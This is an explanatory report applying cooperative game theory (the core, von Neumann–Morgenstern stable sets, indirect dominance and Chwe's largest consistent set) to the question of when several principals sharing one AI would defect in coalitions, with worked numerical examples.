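# Farsighted coalitional stability and chains of defection from a shared AI

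## When is an AI shared by several principals stable?

An agreement among several parties is coalitionally stable when no group of them could do better by leaving together and making its own arrangement. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve by binding agreement and how they might divide the result. Economists use it to study exchange, elections and the supply of public goods.

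A shared AI is one that several principals hold in common. A principal is a person, firm, state or group whose interests the AI ought to serve and who has a say in its objectives. Principals defect when, alone or together, they act on a preference for an AI of their own. Under the usual test of stability, the core, only the immediate result of a defection matters, and a principal who reasons this way is myopic. A farsighted principal judges a defection by the state in which the whole chain of later defections ends. Myopic and farsighted principals can therefore disagree about whether the same shared AI is stable.

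### What the principals divide

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. A machine that serves both has to compromise wherever their wishes conflict. In the simplest model, it maximises the weighted sum w1·U1 + w2·U2, where U1 and U2 measure how well an outcome suits each nation, and the weights w1 and w2 set how much the machine favours each. The nations would then bargain over the weights. Each could instead build its own machine, and Critch expects them to do so if joint ownership is not attractive enough to both.

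Fixed weights can leave mutual gains unused when the principals disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy. No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can follow it. Critch and Russell prove more generally that an AI that leaves no mutual gain unused has to shift weight over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the AI observes.

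An arrangement that every principal welcomed at the start may later give one of them a reason to defect. Once the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing, so he will want to leave if leaving would still get him anything. A claim that a shared AI is stable therefore has to specify when the principals choose. In the examples below, a principal's payoff is what it expects to get, by its own beliefs, when it decides whether to stay.

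Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates such bargaining among states in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a consortium of democracies that would build advanced AI together. Votes would follow equity, and the United States would hold 52% of them, so it could carry most decisions alone. Changes to the alignment targets, the fundamental aims that the developers give the model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The sketch also lists threats that other democracies could make to bring the United States in, including starting a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". The members would therefore share influence over the AI's objectives, and the possibility of a second AI would give each of them some bargaining power over the first.

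### Coalitions, states and payoffs

A coalition is any group of principals able to act together, from a single principal to all of them (the grand coalition). A state specifies who shares an AI with whom and what each principal gets. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Debraj Ray writes a state as a partition of the players into coalitions, paired with a payoff for each player.

The feasible set of a coalition S, written V(S), contains the lists of payoffs that the members of S can secure on their own. For Alice and Bob with an ordinary robot that ignores the colour of the cake, it contains (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). It also contains lotteries over these, because Critch and Russell assume that the principals can have their agent pick one of several policies at random, once, at the start. A fair coin flip between (30, 0) and (0, 30) gives each of them 15 on average, which is less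 than the 20 each would get from the even split.

If the members can pay each other in something they all value alike, usually money, a coalition's feasible set reduces to a single total, v(S), which it can divide as it likes. Game theorists call this special case transferable utility (TU). The cake is a case of non-transferable utility (NTU). Its three divisions add up to 30, 40 and 30, so there is no fixed total, and raising Alice from 20 to 30 lowers Bob by 20.

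Principals of a shared AI mostly can't transfer payoffs to one another at a known rate. Some of what they hold may be transferable, such as equity in Forethought's consortium, which would pay a financial return. But if one government cares how an AI treats political speech and another cares about its military use, they have no common currency in which one can compensate the other at a known rate. The feasible sets below therefore list each principal's payoff instead of giving a total.

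An important assumption is that V(S) depends only on S. What A and B get from an AI of their own is the same whether C builds a rival, joins someone else's project or does nothing, and C gets nothing from theirs. Ray notes that feasible sets of this kind can represent situations without external effects across coalitions. AI is not an obvious example, since outsiders may suffer from a rival system or benefit from it for free. This report keeps the assumption until it covers payoffs that depend on outsiders. The feasible sets also leave out who speaks first, who makes offers and how long talks last. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* calls this the blocking approach, as opposed to a bargaining approach that specifies such details.

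### Blocking and the core

A coalition blocks a state if its feasible set contains a list that gives every member strictly more than they get now. A list that gives one member much more and another no more is not enough. The core is the set of states that no coalition blocks.

The core matters when nobody can order the members to stay. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, treats membership in the core as the stability condition for a federation of independently owned agents, but only as a diagnostic for agents with a single owner. States and firms that share an AI are in the same position as the independently owned agents, at least as long as no treaty or contract binds them.

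An arrangement can fail the test because of its terms, even when other terms would pass. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) gives an example in which three players with different values must settle on a compromise. (The players live in parts of the universe that cannot interact, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.) Without an agreement, each gets 3. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over having no agreement, gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. Players 1 and 2 block it because they can guarantee each other 5 without player 3, who can do little for them yet receives the most. Payoffs of (5, 5, 3) are also feasible, and no coalition blocks them. An arrangement to share an AI on terms like the first would break up, but the principals could fix this by renegotiating.

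The harder case is an empty core, where some group gains by leaving whatever the terms. In Ray's example, there are three players with transferable utility. Each player alone gets 0, each pair can get a total of a, and all three together can get b. A division is stable only if every pair already receives at least a. Adding this requirement over the three pairs counts each player twice, so 2b ≥ 3a, or b ≥ 3a/2. Suppose a = 6 and b = 8. A single AI shared by all three then gives the highest total, but stability requires a total of at least 9. If they share the 8 equally, each pair has 5.33 and would leave for 6. If A and B take 4 each so that they won't defect together, C gets nothing and can offer A 4.5 out of a joint 6 and keep 1.5, so both gain.

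In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved the general condition for a TU game to have a non-empty core. Suppose each player divides its time among several coalitions, and each coalition operates for the fraction of time that its members give it. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable produces more than the grand coalition does full-time. In the example, each player spends half its time in each of its two pairs, so the three pairs run at half-time and produce 3 × 6/2 = 9. This is more than the grand coalition's 8, so the core is empty. When only the size of a coalition matters, the core is non-empty if and only if no smaller group earns more per member than the whole group does. Majority voting over a fixed prize fails this condition because a bare majority can take everything. Ray adds that for NTU games, a suitable extension of the general condition is sufficient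 for a non-empty core but not necessary.

Some joint projects are stable. Ray shows that when agents with the same taste for a public good pool their resources to produce it, the game is convex, which roughly means that a newcomer adds more to a large group than to a small one. Convex games always have a non-empty core. Principals who agree about what an AI should do, and argue only about who pays for it, are probably close to this case. Treutlein uses a theorem by Herbert Scarf to prove a related result for players whose values differ. If each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every player, some compromise is always stable, provided that outsiders respond to a defection with sensible compromises of their own, even those least favourable to the defectors, and do not carry out threats. The core can be empty only in projects where a third member changes what the first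 two can do for each other.

### Three principals and no stable arrangement

In this example, principals A, B and C share one AI, and each gets 1.5 from it. Any two of them could leave and run an AI for themselves. An AI run by A and B gives A 3 and B 2, one run by B and C gives B 3 and C 2, and one run by C and A gives C 3 and A 2. A principal left alone gets 0. Each coalition's payoffs are fixed, so its members can't bargain over them. The three principals can group themselves in five ways, so there are five states.

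| State | A | B | C | Coalitions that block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI shared by A, B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | every pair |
| A and B share an AI, C is alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | B and C |
| B and C share an AI, A is alone | 0 | 3 | 2 | C and A |
| C and A share an AI, B is alone | 2 | 0 | 3 | A and B |
| Nobody shares an AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | every pair, and all three together |

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the intersection of principals' preferences shrinks rapidly as their number increases, so an AI that has to satisfy three principals may well serve each of them less well than an AI that has to satisfy two. The payoffs of 3 and 2 within each pair mean that one partner has more bargaining power and the AI favors that partner.

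When all three share one AI, any pair gains by leaving together, so every pair blocks the three-way AI. If A and B leave, for example, A goes from 1.5 to 3 and B from 1.5 to 2. C now has nothing and approaches B, who would get 3 with C instead of 2 with A, while C would get 2 instead of 0. B and C form a pair, and A, who helped start the break-up, drops to 0. A then turns to C, who gets 3 with A instead of 2 with B, while A gets 2 instead of 0. That leaves B alone, but B can win A back, because A gets 3 with B instead of 2 with C. A and B are then paired as they were after the first defection, and the cycle can repeat. If nobody shares an AI, any pair gains by forming. Each of the five states is therefore blocked by some coalition, so the core is empty and no arrangement among A, B and C is stable on the myopic test. This test doesn't account for whether A would still leave if A foresaw the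 second step.

This result depends only on the rankings, so any numbers in the same order give the same five verdicts. A prefers the AI with B to the AI with C, the AI with C to the three-way AI, and the three-way AI to nothing. The other two have the same preferences rotated by one place, so B prefers the AI with C to the AI with A, and C prefers the AI with A to the AI with B. In the theory of hedonic games, where players care only about who is in their own group, this game is called "two is a company, three is a crowd".

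If the three-way AI gave each principal 2 instead of 1.5, no pair would block it, because every pair contains one member who would get only 2 by leaving. A shared AI holds together if at least one member of every coalition that might leave would gain nothing by leaving. Letting the three-way AI copy any pair's AI, or choose among the three by lottery, would not stop pairs from blocking it. An equal lottery gives each principal 1.67, so both members of any pair would still gain by leaving. Other lotteries fail too. To satisfy someone in every pair, the three payoffs must add up to at least 5, and the only suitable lists that add up to exactly 5 are (3, 0, 2), (2, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 3). The payoffs from any lottery over the pairs' AIs add up to 5, but no lottery produces one of those lists.

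The empty core, however, depends on the circular pattern, which is contrived. If one entry changes so that A rather than C gets the 3 from their joint AI, the AI of B and C becomes stable. B already has its best result, and C would get 2 from A, the same as it has now. The three-way AI remains unstable because every pair still blocks it. An AI that all the principals share can therefore be unstable without a cycle in who prefers whom, but such a cycle is needed for no arrangement to be stable.

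### How much published work there is

Very little published work treats a jointly controlled AI as a coalitional game. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no paper in which the players are principals who divide influence over one AI's objectives and may leave in subgroups to run another AI. Such a paper may exist under different terminology.

The closest research is on federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train a joint model without handing over their data. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) treats the decision to join as a hedonic game in which each player wants the smallest expected error on its own data. Joining reduces random error by adding data, but it also adds bias because the other members' populations differ. With three players who have 5 samples each, the expected error is 2 for a player alone, 1.5 in a pair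 and 1.3 with all three together, and only the grand coalition is stable. With 25 samples each, the figures are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and all three stay apart. If two players have 5 samples and the third has 25, the only stable outcome is for the two small players to share a model without the third, because their expected error is 1.5 as a pair and 1.55 with everyone. So whether a shared model is stable depends on how well each member could do without it. The same probably holds for principals with large resources of their own.

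*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the word core more directly. It counts a group as a blocking coalition only if its members still come out ahead after each multiplies its new payoff by the group's share of all participants, which is 2/3 for a pair out of three. The AI shared by A, B and C is stable under that rule. A would count 3 × 2/3 = 2 against 1.5, but B would count only 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, so B stays. The scaling also makes the sizes of the payoffs matter. If B's payoff in the pair rose from 2 to 2.5, B would count 1.67 and the pair would block, although no ranking would have changed. Discounting the claims of small groups makes sense for Ray Chaudhury and colleagues' purpose, which is to set a standard of fairness for a public decision. A firm deciding whether to leave a consortium has no reason to apply the discount and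 will compare what it would get with what it has.

They also show how conflict arises even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose two participants have accurate data and a third has data so noisy that no model fits them. A training rule that minimises average error may accept a tenfold increase in the first two participants' error to cut the third's huge error by a tenth, which gives the first two a reason to leave. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), every coalition trains its own model on a weighted sum of its members' objectives, the same form as Critch's weighted sum. Each member's weight there is its share of the coalition's data, whereas the principals of a shared AI would have to bargain over the weights. Their objectives may also conflict in ways that two hospitals' error rates do not.

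A second group of papers applies coalition theory to AI agents. The players in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) are language-model agents that form teams. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studies a similar setting and leaves open whether the core is non-empty when the agents' skills overlap. These results concern how AI agents group themselves for a task and have little bearing on who controls an AI.

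Critch's model has the right players and the right stake, but with only two principals, they can either stay together or separate, and no subgroup can defect together. Critch says the results extend to any number of players, but they give a condition for Pareto optimality, which a policy can meet even when a subgroup would rather leave, as Treutlein's example shows. Forethought's sketch proposes safeguards against defection but does not formally model who would defect with whom.

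The definitions and theorems used so far are standard game theory, and the game itself is borrowed. Treating A, B and C as owners of a shared AI is this report's own illustration, as are the arithmetic on the payoffs and the inferences drawn from them, both here and wherever the three principals reappear. The illustration is not based on any published model of a shared AI or on data about real consortia.

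## Why does it matter what happens after the first defection?

When A and B leave the three-way AI in the example above, A gains at first but drops to 0 once B leaves to join C. The core counts only the initial gain. A notion of stability about ten years older than the core, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), makes some allowance for what happens next.

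### The stable set

One state dominates another if some coalition can block the second by moving to the first, so no state dominates a state in the core. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the same relation to a whole set of states at once. A set Z is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no state in Z dominates another state in Z.
- External stability: for every state outside Z, some state in Z dominates it.

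Suppose three principals, P, Q and R, vote on how to divide 6 units of computing time on their shared AI, and any two of them can carry the vote. The core is empty, as in any majority vote over a fixed prize. But the set of even splits between two principals, (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), is stable. It is internally stable because moving from one of these splits to another benefits only one principal, who can't carry a vote alone. It is externally stable because in any other division at least two principals have less than 3 units, and those two can vote themselves 3 each.

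Each of the three splits still faces objections. From (3, 3, 0), R could offer P 4 units and keep 2, and both would gain. But (4, 0, 2) is outside the set, and Q and R can overturn it with (0, 3, 3). P, who gave up a settled 3 to gain one more unit, ends with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claim that such an objection doesn't count because others will overturn it in turn. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, describe this as a presumption that the objection brings no lasting benefit.

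Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behavior". Once the principals accept a standard, no state that meets it can overturn another that does, and any state that violates it can be overturned by one that meets it. Whether a state belongs to a stable set therefore depends on which other states belong, whereas membership in the core can be checked one state at a time.

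The same game can also have several standards. Suppose the custom is that R gets exactly 1 unit and P and Q divide the other 5 in any way. Within this set, P and Q can gain only at each other's expense, so no pair gains by moving. If R has more than 1, P and Q can take 5 between them and both do better. If R has less than 1, R can join whichever of the other two has less. That principal has at most 3 and could get as much as 5, so both gain. This set is also stable, even though the rules of the vote don't single out R for the small share.

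In *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Nisan (2021) interprets a stable set as the players' shared belief about which outcomes are plausible. If a plausible outcome y dominates x, then x is implausible, since some coalition would move to y. If every outcome that dominates x is implausible, no coalition will move to any of them, so x is plausible. The sets of plausible outcomes that meet both conditions are exactly the stable sets.

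Some games have no stable set. In the example of A, B and C, suppose the set includes the AI of A and B. It then can't include the AI of C and A, because A and B would overturn it. Nothing in the set would overturn the AI of B and C, so that AI would have to be included too. But this would break internal stability, because B and C would overturn the AI of A and B. William Lucas showed in 1968, with a ten-player example, that a game can lack a stable set even with transferable utility. In other games, the core can itself be a stable set. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core* (2026) proves this for a variant of the core in a class of problems about allocating objects under mixed ownership.

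Aumann and Maschler (1964) discounted objections differently in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games*, where a player who faces an objection to its share can answer with a counterobjection. The bargaining set contains every division in which each objection has such an answer, as Maschler, Solan and Zamir explain in their textbook chapter *The bargaining set*.

### Harsanyi's critique

The economist John Harsanyi argued that an objection may be worth making even if others will overturn it. In *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974), he called the definition of stable sets unsatisfactory because it neglects "the destabilizing effect of indirect dominance relations".

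Let x be a state in a stable set, and suppose coalition S can replace it with y, where all members of S do better. By internal stability, y is outside the set. By external stability, some coalition T can then replace y with a state z that is in the set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conclude that S has gained nothing lasting. But S ends up at z, so its members should compare z with x. If they all prefer z, they have good reason to move to y, which, as Ray and Vohra put it, may have been "only a ruse" to bring about z. Internal stability doesn't prevent this, because it means only that z doesn't dominate x in a single move, and S may need T to reach z.

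How well S does at y then doesn't matter, and S might even accept a loss there. This is also a problem for Nisan's interpretation, because a coalition may well move to a state that nobody expects to last.

P foresees ending with 0 and refuses the 4 units, so P's deal with R does not illustrate the problem. For a case that does, suppose D, E and F share an AI worth a total of 6 to them and can divide that total as they like. Any two of them could get a total of 2 from an AI of their own, and one alone gets 0. They begin with equal shares. D then walks out and offers to come back for half of the 6.

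| State | D | E | F | Who can move to the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: all three share the AI equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | D, by leaving |
| y: E and F share an AI, D is alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | all three, by reuniting |
| z: all three share the AI on D's terms | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |

Both x and z are in the core, since every pair already gets at least 3 and could get only 2 by leaving. Every stable set contains the whole core, because a stable set must dominate every state outside it and no state dominates a core state. So x is secure under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition. D's departure is not an objection, because D's payoff falls from 2 to 0. The state z doesn't dominate x, because only D prefers z and D can't impose it alone. Yet D can get from x to z in two moves if E and F accept the offer.

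E and F could try to prevent this by committing never to take D back on worse terms than before. Harsanyi allowed for something similar. In his model, the stable sets are always those of von Neumann and Morgenstern if players adopt bargaining strategies that deliberately discourage the use of indirect dominance. But once D has left, E and F each lose 0.5 by refusing the offer, so D might expect them to give in.

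### Indirect dominance

Chains like D's need a definition that covers any number of moves. State z indirectly dominates state x if there are states x0, x1, …, xm, starting at x0 = x and ending at xm = z, and coalitions S1, …, Sm, such that for each k from 1 to m:

1. Sk has the power to change x(k−1) into xk.
2. Every member of Sk gets strictly more in z than in x(k−1).

A state z indirectly dominates a state x if a chain of moves leads from x to z and each coalition that has to act prefers z to the state it faces when its turn comes. Ray and Vohra call this relation farsighted dominance. A chain of one move is ordinary dominance, so a state that dominates another also dominates it indirectly. The chain can be any length. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, Chwe describes a coalition considering that a second coalition might react, then a third, "and so on, without limit".

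D's chain has two moves. In the first, S1 is D alone, and D compares the 3 it gets at the end with the 2 it has now. In the second, S2 is all three principals. D compares 3 with 0, and E and F compare 1.5 with 1. The 2 that E and F had before the walkout is no longer available, so they agree to terms they would have refused at the start.

Harsanyi also had a stricter version, in which each coalition must gain immediately as well as in the end, so every member of Sk must get more in xk than in x(k−1). D's walkout fails this test. In the looser version, which Ray and Vohra use, players may accept a temporary loss.

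The choice between them can change which states are stable. In *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, Diamantoudi and Xue (2005) took the ten-player game that has no stable set and replaced ordinary dominance with each of Harsanyi's versions. The stricter version gives exactly one stable set, while the looser one gives several. One of these consists of a single division, with 4/5 for each odd-numbered player and 1/5 for each even-numbered player. The total is always 5, so in any other division some player has less than it would get in this one. That player leaves and takes 0, and everyone else gets 5/9. The five odd-numbered players, who can secure a total of 4 by themselves, then take 4/5 each. This chain works only if a player who leaves can also reset everybody else's payoffs to 5/9, and Ray and Vohra reject such power over outsiders.

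The looser version suits negotiations in which nobody receives anything until the talks end. Harsanyi's abstract describes players who accept cuts in their "provisional" payoffs. If D has to go without the shared AI for years, what it loses during those years matters. Suppose D looks ahead n years, weights every year equally, and spends the first t of them alone. D then gets 3(n − t) by walking out and 2n by staying, so it gains by walking out only if t is less than a third of n. If D looks ahead nine years, for example, it must be alone for less than three. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* distinguishes models in which the whole stream of payoffs counts from those in which payoffs arrive only once.

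### Punishing or rewarding the first defector

Looking ahead can make a principal more willing to leave, as with D, or less willing, as with P. The same paper illustrates both effects with two small games. Player 1 can move from state a to state b, and player 2 can then move from b to either c or d, where the game ends. Player 1 wants to end at c and avoid d. In one game player 2 prefers d, so player 1 should stay at a. In the other, player 2 prefers c, so player 1 should move. Player 1's preferences can be the same in both games. For example, player 1 might be a firm considering leaving a consortium, where c is a new partnership with player 2, a second firm, and d is a partnership between player 2 and a competitor. The first firm's decision then depends on which partner the second would choose.

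Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that foresight can sustain cooperation that myopic players would abandon. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or refuse. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, while a player who refuses alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by refusing, whatever the other does. But a farsighted player foresees that the other will then refuse too, to get 1 instead of 0, and so compares the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual refusal. Mutual cooperation therefore belongs to the stable set under indirect dominance.

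With foresight, mutual refusal is also stable if the players can only move separately. A player who starts to cooperate alone drops to 0 and gives the other 4, and the other has no reason to cooperate too, since that would reduce their payoff to 3. If the players can also move together, they will leave mutual refusal at once, and only mutual cooperation remains stable. Similarly, whether foresight helps principals who have each built their own AI return to a shared one may depend on whether they can act jointly.

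### When only the defectors defect again

Some chains of defection make no difference to the core. One objection to the core is that it lets a coalition block a state even if the coalition would fall apart right after leaving. Suppose four principals share an AI and each gets 2. Three of them could leave and get 3 each, but two of those three would then drop the third and get 4 each. The third should foresee this and refuse to join, so perhaps the group of three isn't a serious threat and the shared AI is safer than it seems.

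It isn't safer, because the two who end up with 4 each could have left together at the start. Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, proves that this holds in general. He defines credible coalitions recursively. A player alone is always credible, and a larger coalition is credible if it can choose payoffs that no credible coalition inside it would block. The modified core is the set of states that no credible coalition blocks, and it is identical to the core even though fewer coalitions can block.

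To prove this, suppose coalition S blocks a state h by offering its members payoffs s, but S is not credible. Then some credible coalition T inside S blocks s with payoffs t. Each member of T gets more under t than under s, and more under s than under h, so T can block h without S ever forming. The same reasoning applies to longer chains in which each group that leaves is part of the one before. The members of the last group took part in every earlier defection and gained each time, so they prefer the final result to the original state and could have gone straight to it.

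Ray's argument requires that T can get t regardless of what everyone else does, which follows from the assumption that a coalition's feasible set depends only on its own members. It also requires that nobody outside S takes part in the later moves. If three firms leave a consortium of ten and two of them later drop the third, the core already accounts for the threat from those two. If one of the three instead returns to the consortium, or joins a firm that never left, the argument no longer applies.

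The first defection may leave outsiders worse off, so they can gain from a later defection without gaining over the original state. In the vote over computing time, Q falls from 3 to 0 when P accepts R's offer, then joins R to get back to 3. Q would have gained nothing by joining R at the start. Similarly, E and F gain by taking D back on D's terms only because D's walkout has already halved their payoff. Principals who use the core to check a shared AI would therefore overlook D's threat, since no group, including D alone, gains from its own immediate move.

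## Can fear of later defections hold a shared AI together?

Looking ahead kept P from accepting R's offer, and it may also keep A in the three-way AI, since B could later leave A for C. Chwe based a definition of stability on this kind of deterrence, for settings where coalitions form freely and act publicly but can't make binding contracts.

### The largest consistent set

Under Chwe's definition, one possible bad ending is enough to deter a defection. An ending is bad if at least one of the defectors gets no more there than it had at the start. It counts as possible only if it is stable itself, so the definition has to identify all the stable states at once. A set K of states is consistent if it contains exactly those states x that meet this condition: for every coalition S, and every state d that S can move to from x, K contains a state e such that

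1. e is d itself, or e indirectly dominates d (a chain of willing coalitions leads from d to e); and
2. at least one member of S gets no more in e than in x.

A game can have several consistent sets. The largest consistent set is the one that contains all the others.

When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds it, and *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation Games with Positive Spillovers* (Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2004) uses that procedure as the definition. The procedure starts with all the states and deletes each one from which some coalition can defect and leave all its members better off, whatever follows. It then repeats the check, counting only the remaining states as possible endings, until a round deletes nothing. Deletions in one round can lead to more in the next, because the first round may delete the bad ending that deterred a coalition from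 defecting.

Chwe meant to exclude a state only when we can be confident that it can't be stable, so a state that survives might be stable but isn't guaranteed to be. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) describes a similar limit of farsighted concepts in general. They identify which states can be stable, but they include no probabilities, no discounting of the future and no path by which the players would reach those states.

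Under this definition, D's walkout no longer rules out the equal split. D left a split of 2 each, which reduced E and F to 1 each, and hoped to return for 3. But all three would also gain by going back to the equal split. If they do, D ends with the 2 it had at the start, so it can't count on gaining by leaving. Every other defection from the equal split can also lead back to it, so the split is in the largest consistent set.

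### All five states survive

Suppose that any two of the principals A, B and C can set up their own AI from any state, that any principal can leave alone, and that all three can unite. Anyone not involved in a move stays where they are, so if A leaves the three-way AI, B and C still share one.

In the first round every state still counts as a possible ending, including the one the defectors move to, so a defection is deterred if it leaves any of its members no better off at once. For example, A acting alone can't gain by leaving the three-way AI, because it would get 0. Only defections in which every member gains at once need checking, and these are the ones that made the core empty.

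| State (payoffs of A, B, C) | Defection that pays at once | What could follow | Who is no better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI for all three (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | A and B leave together | B and C pair up | A gets 0 instead of 1.5 |
| A and B share an AI (3, 2, 0) | B and C pair up | C and A pair up | B gets 0 instead of 2 |
| B and C share an AI (0, 3, 2) | C and A pair up | A and B pair up | C gets 0 instead of 2 |
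| C and A share an AI (2, 0, 3) | A and B pair up | B and C pair up | A gets 0 instead of 2 |
| Nobody shares an AI (0, 0, 0) | A and B pair up | B and C pair up | A gets 0, as before |

The other two pairs that could leave the three-way AI, or form when nobody shares one, face the same problem with the names rotated. In the only remaining defection, all three start sharing an AI when nobody does. This could end with A and B leaving and C back at 0. So the first round deletes none of the five states, and all of them are in the largest consistent set.

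The core contained none of the five states. Fear of a second defection does protect the three-way AI here, but it also protects the other four states, including the one in which nobody shares an AI and everyone gets nothing. That state survives only because A would end up exactly as well off as before. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch also define a version in which a coalition moves if one member gains and none loses, which they think reasonable when members can make very small payments to one another. In that version, B could persuade A to move with a small payment, so the state in which nobody shares an AI would not survive, but the other four would.

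Mutual fear can keep rules in place as well as hold groups together. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies self-maintaining voting rules, meaning rules that no coalition prefers to replace. The set of such rules is strictly larger when voters look ahead.

### When a defector has nothing to fear

The three-way AI survives because A could end up with less than it has now. If A could run its own AI worth 2.2 to it, A would get 2.2 in the two states where it is alone, and nothing else would change.

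| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI shared by A, B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B share an AI, C is alone | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C share an AI, A is alone | 2.2 | 3 | 2 |
| C and A share an AI, B is alone | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody shares an AI | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

A gets 1.5 in the three-way AI and at least 2 in every other state. If A leaves, nobody can rebuild the three-way AI without it, and A would never agree to return. Every ending is therefore better for A than staying, so the first round deletes the three-way AI.

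The same round deletes three more states. C can no longer get A to give up running its own AI by offering it 2, so nothing can break up B and C once they share an AI. B therefore leaves A for C, and B and C also pair up if nobody shares an AI. If C and A share one, A leaves, because it gets at least 2.2 afterwards. The only state left is the one in which B and C share an AI and A runs its own, and it is now also the only state in the core.

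The result depends on the value of A's solo AI. At 1.8, the procedure still deletes the three-way AI, but A would again leave its solo AI for C's offer of 2, so the cycle among the pairs returns and the other four states survive. At 1.5 or below, all five survive. Fear therefore stops holding the three-way AI together once A can get its present payoff alone. A principal with enough computing power and staff to do as well alone as in the consortium has no reason to fear later defections, and the others can keep it only by giving it more.

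Contracts would also remove the fear. If, under the original payoffs, A and B could sign a permanently enforceable agreement not to leave the AI they share, B couldn't go to C. A would be certain to get 3 and B to get 2, so the three-way AI would no longer be stable. Its stability therefore depends on Chwe's assumption that coalitions can't bind themselves. If courts or treaties can enforce agreements within small groups, but nothing binds the whole consortium, the small groups become safer to join and the consortium becomes easier to leave.

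### Existence

The original example, which has no stable set under ordinary dominance, has none under indirect dominance either. Longer chains make no difference. Once A and B share an AI, A has its best result, and B can gain only by going to C. The other pairs are in the same position, so the previous section's argument that no stable set exists still applies. Suzuki and Muto report that Chwe counted such cases in favour of the largest consistent set, which can exist when a stable set doesn't.

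Chwe's proof that the largest consistent set is non-empty covers finite and countably infinite sets of states. It doesn't cover an ordinary TU game, in which a total can be divided in a continuum of ways, and Chwe noted that a proof for such games was difficult. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that every TU game has a non-empty largest consistent set. In most of these games, a single division indirectly dominates every other. That division is by itself a stable set under indirect dominance, and the largest consistent set contains every such stable set.

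The existence result is encouraging, but the same paper shows that the largest consistent set may exclude very little. Béal and colleagues prove that if there are at least four players, and any two separate coalitions get a strictly higher total by merging, the set contains every division of the full group's total that gives each player at least what it could get alone.

A game from their paper makes this concrete. A coalition of s players has a total of s², so a player alone gets 1, a pair 4, three players 9, and all four 16. Consider the division (13, 1, 1, 1). Players 2, 3 and 4 could leave and take 3 each. The core excludes the division for this reason. But the proof supplies a continuation that leaves player 2 with nothing to show for the defection:

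1. Players 2, 3 and 4 leave, and the payoffs become (7, 3, 3, 3).
2. Player 1 moves alone, and the payoffs become (1, 1, 13, 1).
3. Player 4 moves alone, and they become (13, 1, 1, 1) again.
4. Players 3 and 4 form a pair and take 2 each, which gives (11, 1, 2, 2).

Player 1 accepts a loss in step 2 because it will rise from 7 to 11. Player 4 has 1 when it moves, player 3 has 1 when it joins player 4, and both end with 2. So every player who moves in steps 2 to 4 is willing to do so. But player 2, which helps start the defection, ends with the 1 it began with, and this is enough to deter it.

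The chain is hard to believe because in step 2 a player who leaves alone decides that player 3 will get 13. Béal and colleagues let a moving coalition choose everyone's payoffs, as long as its own members take no more than their coalition's total. Ray and Vohra reject this power over outsiders. Some of the permissiveness therefore comes from the rules about what a coalition can do when it moves. But the example of A, B and C has no such rule, and nothing is excluded there either.

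Even under these generous rules, the largest consistent set excludes some divisions. In another of their games, four players together can secure 7, any three can secure 5, and smaller groups get 0. The division (0, 0, 0, 7) is excluded because players 1, 2 and 3 can move to (1, 1, 1, 4), and no later chain can return any of them to 0. If one of them ended with 0, the other three would hold the full 7. Those three would have to be the last coalition to move, but they can secure only 5. As with A and its solo AI, the defectors leave because they can't end up back where they started.

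### Any conceivable bad ending

The main complaint against the largest consistent set is that it deters coalitions too easily. Even if nine of a defection's ten possible endings are good for all the defectors, the tenth still deters them. The stable set with indirect dominance goes to the opposite extreme, since one good ending is enough to make a coalition leave. Suzuki and Muto call the first kind of defector pessimistic and the second optimistic.

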